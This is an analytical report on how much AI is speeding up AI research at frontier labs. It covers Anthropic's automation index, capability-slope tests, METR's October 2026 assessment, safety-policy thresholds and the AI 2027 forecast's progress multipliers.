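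Claude has also improved at problems that engineers can't specify in advance, such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing. On the most open-ended tasks Anthropic's staff gave Claude Code, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A second copy of Claude judged each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly finished the job without needing corrections. The rate may change when staff assign different kinds of tasks. Also, in every session a person had already decided that the problem was worth solving.

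### A research question without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions whose answers no program could score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and asked the original authors to grade the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it can handle. The agents could not look up the findings because neither paper was public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credits for chips.

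The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. People only handled logistics, such as credentials and a deadline extension, fixed one bug in the software around the model, and asked for a more readable rewrite. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed eleven collaborators beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

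Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early attempts, but the problems came later. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches within fourteen hours, rejected each one on small tests with artificial data, and then, with 110 hours left, wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded that paper, called the step from a few failures to a general impossibility "a huge leap".

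The agents had also been told to have other AI systems review their drafts, and those systems found many of the flaws that the human experts found later. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. To check whether the software around the model was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex software. This agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, but its experiments were still too small to support its conclusions. It did find a real dataset to work on, which the Claude agents had mostly not done.

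Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, a bias that Kirgis and colleagues disclose. They could not use Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The result therefore describes particular models in mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with Fable 5 and Opus 5. The result suggests that a researcher who handed over a whole project of this kind would have received little of value, while one who stayed involved and redirected the agent after each setback could have had the engineering done with little effort.

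### Testing judgement one step at a time

Anthropic has tested smaller decisions. In sessions from January to March 2026 where its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, it found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour and later had to get back on track. Each model received only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview.

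Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, which gives any competent model an advantage. If a model and the researcher each independently pick a good step half the time, and the judge settles ties at random, the two are equally skilled. Yet when the researcher has chosen badly, the model wins 75 per cent of comparisons, because it wins outright in half the cases and takes half of the ties in the rest. When the researcher has chosen well, the same model wins only 25 per cent. An equally skilled model can therefore look much better or much worse than the researcher, depending on the choice of moments.

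Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a fifth of all moments were detours and the rest were well chosen, someone who always followed the model's advice would take the better step about 29 per cent of the time (0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 20). The model's step would be better half the time only if about two thirds of moments were detours. This estimate is rough because the two sets are extremes and most moments probably lie between them. But the 64 per cent result is not evidence that the model has better judgement than the people it was compared with, and Anthropic warns that the test is not a like-for-like comparison.

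The second set checked whether the judge simply preferred Claude's suggestions, and the low score there is reassuring. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than either figure alone, because every model was tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

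Choosing a next step is a matter of tactical taste. Baig and colleagues tested something closer to strategic taste by asking whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on 53 per cent of pairs, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after keeping only preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, and to 77 per cent after keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs.

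Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60 per cent. Nearly all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about 10 points. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions, so it was apparently right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

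A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the model had little room to think and no web access, so neither gave a considered opinion. *TASTE* also measures agreement with researchers, whose preferences could be wrong. *TastyBench* tried to avoid relying on opinion by asking models which papers would collect citations faster. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of whether a project was a good choice.

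Models are better at judging research ideas when the outcome is a number. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) describes a test in which a model reads about two research ideas, such as two methods of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and predicts which will score higher on a set of benchmarks. According to Chan and colleagues, the models outperformed human experts in some cases. Because the predictions can be checked against benchmark results, these comparisons can also supply training data in bulk. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* draws 11,488 such pairs from published benchmark results, over a hundred times as many as the 92 that Baig and colleagues could get from human preferences.

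### Will models learn direction too?

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research enormously even without good research taste. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. Staff could then spend most of their time setting direction, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and each person would steer far more research.

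It is unclear whether incremental work needs little direction, as this argument assumes. A lab with limited chips still has to decide which breakages matter and which fixes to test at full scale. Kirgis and colleagues concede that their agents might do better on incremental questions that require less creativity. They also say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising a well-defined score, as in Anthropic's training-code task. If most of it consists of raising scores, their two rejected papers matter little for the multiplier. Lab employees can answer this much better than outsiders can.

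The other disagreement is over whether taste is just a skill that models have not learned yet. Anthropic notes that models once failed to explain why a joke was funny and later learned to, and it reads the next-step test as an early sign of the same pattern. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues offer some support for this view. If a model can reliably tell good research from bad, a company can use it to score other models' work in training, which would provide the score that research direction now lacks. But both papers in that study were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewers recognised bad papers or would have rejected any paper.

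There is also evidence that models don't automatically gain research taste as their general ability improves. Two of the strongest models did no better than guessing on Baig and colleagues' benchmark. When Ai2, a research institute, used models to simulate twelve months of AI research, it found that the resulting papers were less novel and less diverse than those people had actually written. Anthropic acknowledges that more compute and data might never give models the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, though it thinks a general stall in progress is unlikely.

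Models will probably learn to make small choices about what to run next well before they learn to choose a year's research programme. Laboratories make these small choices thousands of times a week and see the results within hours, while examples of year-long programmes are few and experienced people disagree about them. Better short-term choices would make each experiment more informative, which raises the limit that scarce chips place on the multiplier. The size of this gain depends on the gap between ordinary and excellent judgement, which AI 2027 estimated using a small survey of researchers. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will soon settle the disagreement between people who expect acceleration and people who expect a plateau, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

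### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the database economists use to break American jobs into tasks. The paper lists over sixty tasks in frontier AI research, such as watching a training run for faults, and rates each by how far current AI automates it.

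| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1: marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing | The work, much as before |
| AL2: assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| AL3: collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4: leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
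| AL5: autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the share at under 1 per cent in February, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its* puts it at 1 per cent in March. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

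Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic used its own models to assign levels to its work from internal records, such as Slack messages and documents, and those models might rate Claude's contribution generously. The records also depend on how staff describe their work, and staff may describe the same work differently once they are used to delegating. The speed of the rise is also hard to interpret because a task counts towards the 26 per cent only once it moves from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks sat just below that line in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of them across.

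"Leads" also sounds closer to choosing the research direction than it is. At AL4 a person still supplies the request, so Claude can lead a task without any say in whether it was worth doing. The automated research intern that OpenAI says it has built has the same limit. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and says that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. An agent that needs that much help can still fit Epoch AI's description of AL4, which allows for people correcting the agent's course.

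### Why a share of the work is not a multiplier

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index records who does the work, not how much time this saves, so the same 26 per cent is compatible with very different speed-ups.

Suppose that, of every 100 hours the work would have taken without AI, 26 would have gone to work that Claude now leads, 64 to work it now collaborates on, and 10 to the rest. The next table shows the labour uplift for several guesses about how much staff time is still needed. It converts each uplift into a progress multiplier, using equal weights for labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 1.

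| Staff time still needed where Claude leads | Staff time still needed where it collaborates | Labour uplift | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | All | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| A tenth | All | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| A tenth | Four fifths | 1.57 | 1.25 |
| A tenth | Half | 2.24 | 1.50 |

The multiplier ranges from 1.07 to 1.50 while the index stays the same. Most of the difference comes from the work on which Claude only collaborates, because there is much more of it than of the work Claude leads. In the second row, the labour uplift is 1.31. Doubling the share of work that Claude leads, and reducing the collaborative share by the same amount, would raise it to 1.88. Halving the staff time needed for the collaborative work instead would raise it to 2.24.

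The table also assumes that the percentages describe work before AI, but Anthropic's index describes its current work, after staff have shifted towards whatever Claude does well. If 26 per cent of today's staff hours go to work that Claude leads, and that work would take ten times as long by hand, the uplift on new tasks is 3.34, compared with 1.31 in the table. Nobody would have done some of this work without AI, perhaps, which would inflate the share without adding much progress.

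Redwood Research makes a similar argument about code. It guesses that if AI writes 90 per cent of a company's code, engineers become less than twice as productive, rather than ten times, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. Kwa is more optimistic. Starting from the eightfold increase in code merged at Anthropic, he estimated researchers' uplift from coding agents at above 2 with every model he tried. His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, which would be false if Redwood Research is right about low-value code. He notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

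Knowing how researchers spend their time would help with the conversion. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track this, along with headcount and how they divide their compute, and that they run controlled trials comparing people working with and without AI. If Anthropic published staff hours for each kind of task before and after Claude took the lead, outsiders could replace the guesses in the first two columns of the table with measurements.

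## Inferring the multiplier from the pace of new models

A forecaster can also estimate the multiplier from how fast new models improve. If AI speeds up research, models should improve faster than before, and whatever part of the speedup does not come from extra chips or staff is the effect of AI. Surveys, timed tasks and automation indices start from people's work instead, and each needs several guesses to get from there to the pace of research. The top-down method also avoids having to work out how a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, which Whitfill and Cunningham of METR call the most uncertain relationship in the feedback loop.

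Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index normally rises by 15 points a year, half from growing compute and half from better algorithms. With a multiplier of 2, algorithms would add 15 points instead of 7.5, and the index would rise by 22.5. The multiplier is therefore the observed rise minus compute's 7.5 points, divided by 7.5. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier has recently risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, which gives a multiplier between 0.87 and 1.13. Taken at face value, this means AI makes almost no difference to the pace of algorithmic progress.

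Even a faster rise would not all be due to AI. If the index rose by 22.5 points in a year when the company doubled its research staff on top of its usual hiring, some of the rise would come from the extra people. With an elasticity of 1 and a labour weight of one third, they alone would make algorithmic progress 1.26 times faster, bringing its contribution to about 9.4 points. Algorithms actually contributed 15 points, so the multiplier is 15/9.4, or 1.6 instead of 2.

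### Why a steady trend can hide a speed-up

The face-value calculation assumes that without AI the index would have kept rising at its old rate. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the observed rise at 15 points.

| Assumption | Points from compute | Points algorithms would bring without AI | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changed | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Ideas became harder to find, so unaided progress fell by a third | 7.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
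| AI already made the earlier progress 1.25 times faster | 7.5 | 6 | 1.25 |
| Compute growth slowed by a third | 5 | 7.5 | 1.33 |
| The index now misses a fifth of the true gain | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

These effects can also combine. If AI had already been making progress 1.25 times faster, and unaided progress then fell by a third with no visible change in the trend, the multiplier would now be 1.88.

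In the second row, the easy ideas are gone, so the lab needs a multiplier of 1.5 to keep its old pace. Anthropic expects returns to research effort to fall over time, though nobody has measured how fast they are falling at a frontier lab.

The third row's baseline is a problem because it already includes some help from AI. Epoch AI believes that the index began to rise faster in early 2024, when researchers already had coding assistants. A comparison with the trend since then therefore measures only how much the multiplier has grown, not its full size.

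The index can miss gains when its tests are too easy. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Its August 2026 risk report described a clearer case of a missed gain, in an internal model called Model 2. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the index, about a month of progress, yet staff noticed the improvement and it did far better on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic did not train it in the general skills that the index measures, because only its own staff would use it. Ability at research matters more for the multiplier than the general score does.

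The public frontier also reflects only the best model from any company, so a lab that trails the leader can speed up a great deal without moving it. A test for one lab therefore has to track that lab's own models.

### Thresholds that companies state as speed-ups

Anthropic has a practical reason to run such a test. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, has a threshold for automated research. In version 3.1, a model could cross it by substituting for all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by automating research in a way that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic's example of the second is a doubling, which it describes as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August updated the threshold, but later descriptions still centre on a doubling.

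Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward Anthropic's threshold, because the company wants to detect an early feedback loop, and a doubling from hiring or new chips would not be one. Anthropic therefore uses the overall pace of progress to check whether the threshold can be ruled out. If progress has not sped up, it reasons, AI cannot have sped it up much, and if progress has sped up, the company has to find out why. That reasoning works for the pace of progress but not for the multiplier. In the table's second row, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster than it would otherwise be, but the pace never changes.

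OpenAI also states its highest threshold as a speed-up, but a much larger one than Anthropic's doubling. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains this pace for several months. Going five times as fast requires a multiplier of 9 if algorithms account for half of progress, or 7 if they account for two thirds. Under the same two assumptions, doubling the pace requires a multiplier of 3 or 2.5.

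### The slope test

Anthropic introduced its test in the system card for Mythos Preview, using its own version of the Epoch index, called the AECI. Both indexes use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model on one scale, so a model can have a score without taking every benchmark. The AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks link the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not comparable with the public ones.

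The company then plots its own models by date, keeping only those that set a new high, each in its best configuration. It picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean that capability was rising twice as fast after the breakpoint.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, but the line after the break covers only about two months. Anthropic tried removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then. The size of the bend varied a lot across these checks, and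 Anthropic was most uncertain about whether a different reasonable choice of benchmarks would have changed the result.

Anthropic concluded that progress had sped up but that AI had not doubled its pace. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. The interviews rely on people judging how much AI helped them, and developers in METR's trial judged this badly. AI can contribute without supplying the idea, for instance by getting the code for an experiment ready a week sooner.

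Anthropic also argued that the threshold concerns future progress, while the slope up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models, since Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor. Its remaining reasons were its estimate that a fourfold staff uplift less than doubled the pace of progress, and that early claims about the model's discoveries had proved overstated when checked. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and based it mainly on a judgement that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers.

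The April version of the test moves its breakpoints forward with each release, so it increasingly understates a lasting speedup. If a company doubled its pace and kept it there, the earlier trend line would gradually include the faster models, and the ratio would fall back towards 1. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2024 pace, avoids this.

### Did Mythos Preview start a faster trend?

A single strong model can make progress look faster without any lasting change in its pace. Suppose a company's score rises by 15 points a year and one model adds a one-off gain of 6 points. Two months after the point just before that gain, the score has risen by 8.5 points instead of 2.5, so progress seems 3.4 times faster. After a year it has risen by 21 instead of 15, and the apparent speed-up is 1.4. Distinguishing a one-off gain from a faster trend requires results from later models.

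Opus 4.7, released shortly after Mythos Preview, pointed to a one-off gain. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 put it about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above. But Mythos Preview arrived too late to have helped much with Opus 4.7.

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave four possible explanations for the jump. Anthropic had been behind on the public index and may have caught up. It may have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it could not keep increasing at that rate. Models may be learning general skills that make progress on long tasks self-reinforcing. Or AI may have sped up Anthropic's research. Todd favoured the first two. On Anthropic's index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months, or in three allowing another month for a full release.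 He estimated the labour uplift at about 1.6, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times faster, far less than the two or three times needed to explain the jump.

The compute explanation is numerically plausible. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. If compute triples every year and each tripling adds 7.5 points, a training run 2.3 times larger than the trend predicts would add 5.8 points. However, price is a poor guide to a model's size, and size is a poor guide to training compute.

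Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on the public index. According to a commenter on Todd's post, the technology writer Ramez Naam had converted Anthropic's own scores to the public scale to compare them with those of OpenAI and Google models, so this was not a separate measurement. The same model can be a large advance for Anthropic and an ordinary one for the industry if Anthropic started from behind.

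Naam extended the argument in September 2026, saying that automation at the labs had risen without a matching rise in the pace of progress. The public index supports him, and a measure such as Anthropic's automation index can climb quickly while the pace stays the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed the same month that AI was advancing much faster because AI now builds AI. He also called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. They may disagree partly because Amodei had access to models that Anthropic had not released.

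### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI and described the model as far from substituting for the company's researchers. The measured speed-up was still growing, however. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that card put it at 1.5 or more, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. He concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

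METR's staff saw those models during eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to internal scores, compute data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index, the speed-up since October 2025 is 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times a trend of 15 points a year, the index rises by an extra 13.5 points in a year, so a one-off gain of 6 points would explain less than half of the speed-up.

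The estimate depends on the models one includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

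METR also worries about the baseline, because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may also overstate the real improvement. Both problems would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the cause. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Anyone converting METR's result into a multiplier would also have to subtract any unusual growth in experiment compute.

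The next table makes that conversion, crediting AI with 80 per cent of the speed-up and assuming that nothing else changed.

| Measured pace against the earlier trend | Pace with only AI's part of the speed-up | Multiplier if algorithms are half of progress | Multiplier if algorithms are two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.64 | 1.48 |
| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
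| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 | 2.44 | 2.08 |
| 2.8 (high end of the interval) | 2.44 | 3.88 | 3.16 |

A central multiplier of 2.1 to 2.4 is well above the 1.3 implied by Redwood Research's spring estimate of labour uplift. These figures are relative to a period when AI already helped, so they would be slightly higher if compared with no AI at all. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at about 12 times by October. Using Anthropic's earlier method of converting staff uplift, that would imply an overall pace of about 1.55, not far from the 1.72 in the table, though METR regards the polls as very weak evidence.

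Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to interpret what they saw. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

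Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends on how strictly one reads it. If the pace of progress doubles and AI causes 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, slightly short of two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for August finds it plausible that the July models had crossed it, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

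On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible. Anthropic had argued in April that the slope test could not show what the newest model would contribute to its successors, and its statement to investors was a forecast of that contribution.

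Later readings may be harder to interpret. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and move dozens of staff from model development to security and monitoring. If a year's progress took six weeks longer to reach the index, the measured pace would fall by about 10 per cent. A forecaster who did not allow for the delay would conclude that AI had become less useful to research.

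## How AI 2027 arrived at multipliers from 5 to 2,000

METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up from existing models, but the AI systems in Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast did not exist yet. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead asked researchers hypothetical questions, guessed how a very capable AI would change a laboratory's work, and multiplied the numbers together. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because there is so little evidence.

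AI 2027 supposes that OpenBrain, its fictional company, has a superhuman coder in March 2027, and estimates how long the company would then take to reach superintelligence if training compute stopped growing. The forecast has four milestones, each with its own multiplier.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
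| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding tasks | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research, beating the best human by twice the margin by which the best beats the company's median researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, beating the best professional by a similar double margin | 2,000 | |

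The first three systems must also finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best person, and the company must be able to run 30 copies per human researcher on 5 per cent of its compute. The margins in skill are ratios. For example, if the best researcher were three times as good as the median one, a superintelligent AI researcher would be nine times as good as the best.

### The 5 for a superhuman coder

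Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder makes the coding in a research project about 100 times faster. Overall progress speeds up far less. To estimate how much, they listed what a laboratory could do differently if coding took almost no time, and guessed a range for how much each change would speed up progress.

| Change | Range | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the most valuable project all the chips for a while | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
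| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Designing fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Losing diversity, because the coders are copies of each other | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| All five multiplied | 3.4 to 10 | 5.8 |

The largest gain comes from concentrating compute on the most important team. Suppose that team has 20 per cent of the chips. If it had all of them today, it would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote the code for the next experiment. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment is ready almost as soon as the last one ends, and the team could go about five times as fast. The company gains less, since its other projects have to wait.

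The next two gains come from saving compute. Projects would look for smaller experiments that answer the same question and would shift towards work that needs few chips, such as building complicated software around a model. AI coders would also check each run for bugs and monitor it until it finished, whereas even medium-sized experiments now commonly run overnight unmonitored. More elaborate experiments would test several variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations.

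The interval from 3.4 to 10 is fairly narrow because the calculation treats the five guesses as independent, so an overestimate of one factor tends to offset an underestimate of another. But most of the guesses depend on the same unknown: how far abundant engineering labor can make up for scarce chips. The product would be 1.9 if every true value lay at the bottom of its range and 18 if every one lay at the top. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

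Multiplying the factors also assumes that each gain speeds up research as much after the others as it would alone. That is doubtful, because a lab that has already cut its need for compute to a quarter is probably waiting mostly for people to read results and decide what to do next, so saving more compute would help little.

Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimate from 5.8 to 5, which they call "just a guess". They had reasons to go higher, since a superhuman coder would also help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build better training environments. But they may have missed some bottlenecks, and the same method gave an implausibly high figure for the next milestone.

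The production function from earlier in this report gives a rough check. With an elasticity of 1 throughout, a hundredfold gain in coding makes progress five times faster if coding has about 35 per cent of the total weight, with chips and all other staff work sharing the rest. If labour and compute have equal weights, a fivefold speed-up requires coding to be 70 per cent of what the staff contribute. If coding is only 40 per cent of their contribution, the multiplier is 2.5.

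### The 25 for a superhuman AI researcher

At the next milestone, AI does all of the staff's work, including choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that OpenBrain could use 5 per cent of its compute to run 200,000 copies of this AI, which they treat as equivalent to 50,000 agents that each finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best human. They estimated the multiplier in three ways.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reached a multiplier of 417, with an interval from 130 to 1,900, by starting from the superhuman coder's multiplier and adding seven more factors. Focusing compute, better debugging and smaller experiments would each multiply progress by 1.5 to 3, and even fancier experiments would multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5. Research taste would improve because many agents can think about each decision (2 to 8 times) and because each agent is better (1.5 to 5 times). Lost diversity would multiply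 the total by 0.3 to 1. They set the estimate aside because it "feels too high".

Interviews from March 2024 support that instinct. The interviewers asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies to imagine that every colleague had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates of how much faster AI progress would be ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. They also estimated individual factors, such as reliable debugging and smaller experiments. The products of those estimates had a geometric mean of 14.

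Adding up a list of gains therefore seems to produce inflated totals, which casts doubt on the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, since it came from the same method. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, 25 is 53 per cent of the way from 1 to 417, and the interviewees' 5 is 61 per cent of the way from 1 to 14. If the superhuman coder's total of 5.8 is inflated in the same proportion on this scale, the corrected figure is between 2.6 and 2.9, but Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it only to 5.

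**Building up from polls (26).** They imagined changing the laboratory one step at a time and estimated the effect of each step.

| Step | Effect on progress |
|---|---|
| Every employee works 30 times as fast, with the same chips | 7 times |
| There are also 30 times as many workers | 3 times more (1.5 to 6) |
| Everyone is as good as the company's best researcher | 2.5 times more (1.25 to 5) |
| The workers are mostly copies of each other | 0.25 to 0.95 times |
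| All four multiplied | 26 times (8 to 139) |

The figure of 7 depends on how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their usual compute, and the polls provide little evidence on this. A Twitter poll with 185 responses asked only about having ten times as much compute. About a quarter of respondents expected to go less than 20 per cent faster, and over a third expected to more than double their speed. Only the six AI safety researchers mentioned earlier were asked about a tenth. Their median answer was 0.6 of their current speed, and answers ranged from 0.2 to no slowdown for theoretical work. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the median to 0.4 on their own judgment that frontier research needs more compute.

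AI 2027 then extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth and got 22 per cent of normal speed, though its formula gives 26 per cent. This error matters much less than the choice of 0.4 as the fraction of normal speed at a tenth of the compute. With the poll's median of 0.6, the first step would give 14 instead of 7, and with its lowest answer of 0.2 it would give 2.8. The team also noticed afterwards that AI workers do not sleep. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 for this reason, while Kokotajlo would keep it.

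The extrapolation also assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute. If the elasticity is 0.5, and a tenth of the compute still cuts speed to 0.4, making everyone 30 times faster speeds up progress 5.1 times instead of 7. More importantly, no amount of extra labour can then raise progress above 6 times its original pace, so also having 30 times as many workers would increase the pace by less than a fifth instead of tripling it. With the last two steps unchanged, the multiplier is about 7. Kokotajlo and Lifland would reply that extra workers design better experiments and so get more out of each chip, though the polls did not cover this.

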